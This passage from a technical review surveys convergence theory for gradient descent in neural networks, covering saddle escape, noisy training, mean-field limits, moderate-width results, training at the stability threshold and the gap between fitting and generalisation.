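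Later papers relaxed the conditions. *Gradient Descent Only Converges to Minimizers* (2016) allows saddles that form continuous families. *Gradient descent avoids strict saddles with a simple line-search method too* (2025) lets a search procedure choose the step size, and *A non-autonomous center-stable set theorem for saddle avoidance in optimization* (2026) allows step sizes that shrink to zero, as long as their sum is infinite.

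All of them still require saddles to be strict. For example, gradient descent with small steps on the function x³ converges to the non-strict saddle at 0 from any start between 0 and nearly 1. The same problem arises in linear networks. *Convergence of gradient descent for learning linear neural networks* (2021) shows that gradient descent converges from almost every start to the best linear map of some rank. But that rank may be too low, as it is at the origin of the three-weight network u = abc.

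*Nonconvex Optimization Meets Low-Rank Matrix Factorization* (2018) cautions that escaping a saddle eventually does not mean escaping it quickly. A single saddle usually causes little delay. In the two-weight network with a step size of 0.1, the displacement along the escape direction grows by 10 per cent per step, so it takes about 145 steps to grow from a millionth to 1.

A long series of saddles, however, can make gradient descent extremely slow. *Gradient Descent Can Take Exponential Time to Escape Saddle Points* (Du, Lee and colleagues, 2017) constructs a smooth function of d variables on which gradient descent passes d saddles. While it is near one saddle, the coordinates along which it will escape the later ones shrink. Suppose such a coordinate halves at every step until gradient descent reaches the corresponding saddle, and then grows by half at every step. Each earlier step then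 adds about 1.7 steps to the escape, so the total time is multiplied by about 2.7 with every saddle. If the first saddle takes 10 steps, ten saddles take nearly 80,000. For the paper's function, the number of steps grows exponentially with d, even though the starting point is drawn uniformly from a cube.

Adding a small random move whenever the gradient is nearly zero solves this problem, because no coordinate then stays tiny for long and every saddle takes about the same time to escape. On the same function, this noisy method gets close to a local minimum in a number of steps polynomial in d. The delay doesn't require high dimension, since *A Realistic Example in 2 Dimension that Gradient Descent Takes Exponential Time* (Zuo, 2020) finds exponential escape times for a function of two variables.

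These theorems explain little about practical neural networks, whose losses can have non-strict saddles and bad local minima. A step size below 1/ℓ also keeps the sharpness below half the stability threshold, but in many real training runs the sharpness reaches the full threshold.

### Noise that keeps the kernel well-behaved

*Global Convergence in Deep Networks via the Second Law of Thermodynamics* adds Gaussian noise to gradient flow throughout training, along with a weak pull of the weights towards zero. Over time, the distribution of the weights converges to their initial Gaussian distribution multiplied by a factor proportional to exp(-beta L), where L is the loss and a larger beta means weaker noise.

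The proof compares the distribution of the weights during training with their distribution at the start. If the noise is strong enough, training can raise the probability of an event only by a limited amount, so an event that was exponentially unlikely at the start remains unlikely at any later moment. In a wide network, the smallest eigenvalue of K is exponentially unlikely to be very small at the start. The weights can therefore move far from their starting values while this eigenvalue most probably does not become very small.

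The expected loss falls exponentially to a floor, and weaker noise and a wider network can make that floor as low as desired. For networks with smooth, bounded activations and the standard scaling, reaching a low floor with n training examples takes a width of order n² with one hidden layer and n³ with more, up to logarithms. With 1,000 examples, that is a million or a billion neurons per layer. The noise-free proofs that the paper uses for comparison need only n^(5/3) and n². For one hidden layer, switching off the noise after a while leads to zero loss with high probability.

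In the paper's experiments with a shallow network, the Jacobian turned substantially away from its initial direction when there was noise, so these runs were not lazy. Like the original kernel proof, the argument still requires every eigenvalue of K to be positive. This is why it covers arbitrary bounded labels and needs so many neurons.

### Infinitely many neurons

Mean-field analysis describes a network by the distribution of its neurons. Take the mean-field scaling, with the learning rate multiplied by m so that neurons keep moving however wide the network is,

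u(x) = (1/m)[a_1 σ(w_1·x) + ... + a_m σ(w_m·x)],

and treat each pair (a_p, w_p) as a particle. Mixing two populations of particles mixes the outputs of the two networks in the same proportions. The output is therefore linear in the distribution, and the squared loss is convex in it, although it isn't convex in the weights.

Convexity alone doesn't guarantee that gradient descent succeeds, because gradient descent moves neurons continuously and can't replace one population with a better one. At a bad stationary point, the gradient for the existing neurons is zero, even though adding a new neuron of the right kind would lower the loss. In the two-neuron example, that neuron points along -q and has a negative output weight.

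Chizat and Bach (2018), in *On the Global Convergence of Gradient Descent for Over-parameterized Models*, make sure that such neurons exist by spreading the initial ones over all directions. The output weight of a neuron pointing in direction w changes at a rate of

da/dt = -(average of r σ(w·x) over the training inputs).

If this average isn't zero, the output weight keeps growing in the helpful direction, and the network moves away from the bad point. They proved that enough of the initial spread survives training for this argument to work. In the limit of infinite width, if gradient flow converges, it converges to a global minimum.

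The theorem gives neither a convergence rate nor a sufficient finite width, and it assumes that gradient flow converges. In simple experiments, Chizat and Bach saw the predicted behaviour with fairly few neurons.

Petit, Poon and Peyré (2026), in *On the global convergence of gradient flow for wide shallow models*, extend the result to smooth activations such as GELU, to Gaussian initial weights, and to a single attention layer with infinitely many heads. They also revisit the original argument for bounded activations, part of which needed correcting. They still assume convergence, and write that a general theory for finite non-linear networks "remains elusive".

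*Global Convergence of Gradient Descent for Multi-Layer ResNets with Homogeneous Activation Functions* (Ding, Chen and colleagues, 2021) bounds the gap between the loss of a finite deep residual network and that of its infinite limit. For L layers of M neurons, the gap is at most of order 1/√M or 1/L, whichever is larger. Ignoring constants, the bound is 0.01 for 100 layers of 10,000 neurons each. Ding and colleagues stress that the required network size does not depend on the number of training examples, as it does in kernel proofs. But the infinite-width problem is harder than it is for one hidden layer, because the loss is no longer convex in the distribution of neurons.

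It is unclear how well mean-field theory describes practical deep networks, which mostly use the standard scaling. According to the paper on noisy training, mean-field dynamics may also freeze in deeper networks.

### Networks of moderate width

In *Early Stage Convergence and Global Convergence of Training Mildly Parameterized Neural Networks*, Wang and Ma (2022) need a width that grows only logarithmically with n. They achieve this by avoiding the kernel proof's worst-case bound, which allows for errors along the eigenvector of K with the smallest eigenvalue.

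Wang and Ma assume that training starts from small weights and that the two classes are well separated, meaning that the dot products of inputs are never negative within a class and never positive between classes. Early in training, the errors within a class have the same sign and the kernel entries between its members are not negative, so their contributions to the squared gradient norm r^T K r add up instead of cancelling. The kernel can then be singular without the gradient vanishing. For example, two identical inputs with the same label give the kernel a zero eigenvalue in the direction of the difference between their errors, but that difference is always zero.

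With squared loss and a step size of 0.01, the loss provably falls by a fixed amount within 44 steps. The width must be at least 144 log(2n²/delta), where n is the number of examples and delta is part of the permitted failure probability. For 1,000 examples and delta = 0.01, this is about 2,750 neurons, and the constant 144 is a larger factor than the logarithm, which is about 19.

A second theorem covers several classes and random batches, and doesn't require separated data. In one setting, it guarantees a drop of 0.263 in 34 steps. On 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, the measured drop ranged from 0.345 with 100 neurons to 0.653 with 1,000 neurons, so this bound is unusually close to practice.

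A substantial early drop can still leave the loss far from zero. Wang and Ma prove full convergence only for cross-entropy and similar losses, on separated data and with step sizes adjusted to the current loss. They suggest that reversing the sign of every pixel in one class can make images satisfy the separation condition. This would not work for classifying new images, because it requires knowing their class in advance.

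*A Local Convergence Theory for Mildly Over-Parameterized Two-Layer Neural Network* (Zhou, Ge and Jin, 2021) studies the end of training instead. A student network learns to match a teacher network on Gaussian inputs. Both networks use the absolute value as their activation and have non-negative output weights. Once the loss is below a threshold, gradient descent brings it to zero, and every student neuron lines up with a teacher neuron. The threshold depends on the teacher but not on the number of student neurons.

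Extra student neurons can break the Polyak-Łojasiewicz inequality near a global minimum, so Zhou and colleagues prove a weaker one,

‖∇L‖ ≥ kappa L,

for a positive constant kappa. Under gradient flow, the loss then satisfies dL/dt ≤ -kappa² L², which guarantees a decline like 1/(kappa² t) instead of an exponential one. To guarantee a loss ten times smaller, one must train about ten times as long.

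Getting below the threshold is the step that requires a very wide network. If the neurons' directions are random, the guarantee needs a number of student neurons exponential in the input dimension. If one first estimates the space spanned by the teacher's weight vectors, the number is exponential in the number of teacher neurons instead. Neither this result nor Wang and Ma's early drop explains how a moderately wide network makes progress in the middle of training.

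### Converging at the stability threshold

With large steps, the loss no longer falls at every step, so a different kind of argument is needed. In *Product-Stability*, Gan (2026) considers losses of the form l(ab), where l is a smooth function of the prediction z = ab. The kernel is K = a² + b², and at a minimum z* the sharpness is l''(z*)K. Training starts close to a minimum whose sharpness is slightly above 2/eta.

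The prediction then behaves almost as if gradient descent were acting on l directly with a step size of eta K. This step is too large, so the prediction jumps back and forth across the minimum. The jumps settle into a steady swing if

3 l'''(z*)² - l''''(z*) l''(z*) > 0.

Gan calls this property product-stability. A negative fourth derivative helps because it reduces the loss's curvature away from the minimum. A large third derivative, which makes the loss lopsided, also helps.

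During the swing, the slopes of l at the two ends have opposite signs. Over two steps, K changes by a factor of about

1 + 2 eta² l'(z(k)) l'(z(k+1)),

which is below 1. K slowly shrinks until the sharpness is just below the threshold, and then the swing dies out and the weights converge.

For the loss (a²b² - 1)², which corresponds to a four-layer network with shared weights, the final sharpness is about 2/eta - 8 eta. At a step size of 0.01, that is 199.92, just below the threshold of 200. The theorem does not apply to the two-layer squared loss (ab - 1)², because the third and fourth derivatives of l are zero. Binary cross-entropy is product-stable everywhere, including with soft labels, where the target probability is a value such as 0.9 instead of 1 and the loss therefore has a finite minimum.

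The proof covers two weights that are already near a minimum, so it doesn't explain how sharpness reaches the threshold. Gan also measured a many-dimensional version of the condition in a tanh network on CIFAR-10 and found it clearly positive while the sharpness hovered at the threshold. This is consistent with the theory but doesn't prove that the network converges.

Logistic regression on separable classes allows a more global argument, because the curvature disappears as the fit improves. If all inputs have length at most 1, the sharpness of the average logistic loss never exceeds the loss, since p(1 - p) ≤ -log p. At a step size of 100 the threshold is 0.02, so the sharpness is below the threshold whenever the loss is below 0.02. Gan's review describes work by Wu and colleagues from 2023 and 2024 on this case, in which the unstable stage is temporary. In 2024, Cai and colleagues found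 that two-layer non-linear networks similarly go through an unstable phase and then a stable one.

### Same training loss, different predictions

Zero training loss is only part of success, because models that fit the same examples can disagree on new ones. Consider the network

u(x) = a_1 b_1 x_1 + a_2 b_2 x_2,

with all four weights starting at 0.001 and a single training example, x = (1, 0.5) with target 1. The product a_1b_1 grows faster because x_1 is larger, and its head start compounds. Gradient flow ends with products of about 0.9995 and 0.001. The linearised model fits the same example with coefficients of 0.8 and 0.4. For the new input (0, 1), the real network predicts 0.001 and the linearised one 0.4. The network is right if the target depends only on x_1, but other targets would favour the linearised model.

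A fixed kernel provably needs a lot of data to learn some families of targets. With n training examples and initial outputs of zero, its prediction is a weighted sum of n functions, one per example, and the labels affect only the weights. If there are N possible targets, all of the same size and uncorrelated with one another, then weighted sums of these n functions can capture at most a fraction n/N of the targets' squared size, on average over the targets.

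For example, let each input consist of 1,000 random signs, and let the target be the product of two of them. There are 499,500 such targets, so any fixed kernel needs at least 249,750 examples to halve the average squared error. Yet testing every pair of signs against just 30 random examples almost always identifies the right pair. A network that learns which signs matter could in principle do much better than the kernel, but one still has to prove that gradient descent finds the right signs.

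Bai and Lee proved an advantage in the number of examples needed, but only with their modified training procedure. Wang and Ma instead cite a result about model size, that networks can learn a single neuron efficiently while kernel methods fail unless their number of features is exponential in the input dimension d. The two-neuron theorem does not show that networks need fewer examples. It requires a number of examples proportional to d, which is optimal, but ordinary linear regression achieves the same.

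A guarantee of fitting any labels can even conflict with a guarantee of good predictions. The paper on noisy training quotes a bound by Harel and colleagues on how much the loss on new data can exceed the training loss,

√((beta L(0) + log(n/delta))/(2n)),

where L(0) is the average initial loss and delta the failure probability. With 10,000 examples, beta = 100, L(0) = 0.5 and delta = 0.01, the bound is about 0.06. If the labels are random, no network can predict new ones, so the training loss must stay high too. To fit arbitrary labels, beta has to grow at least in proportion to n, and the bound then no longer shrinks as the dataset grows.
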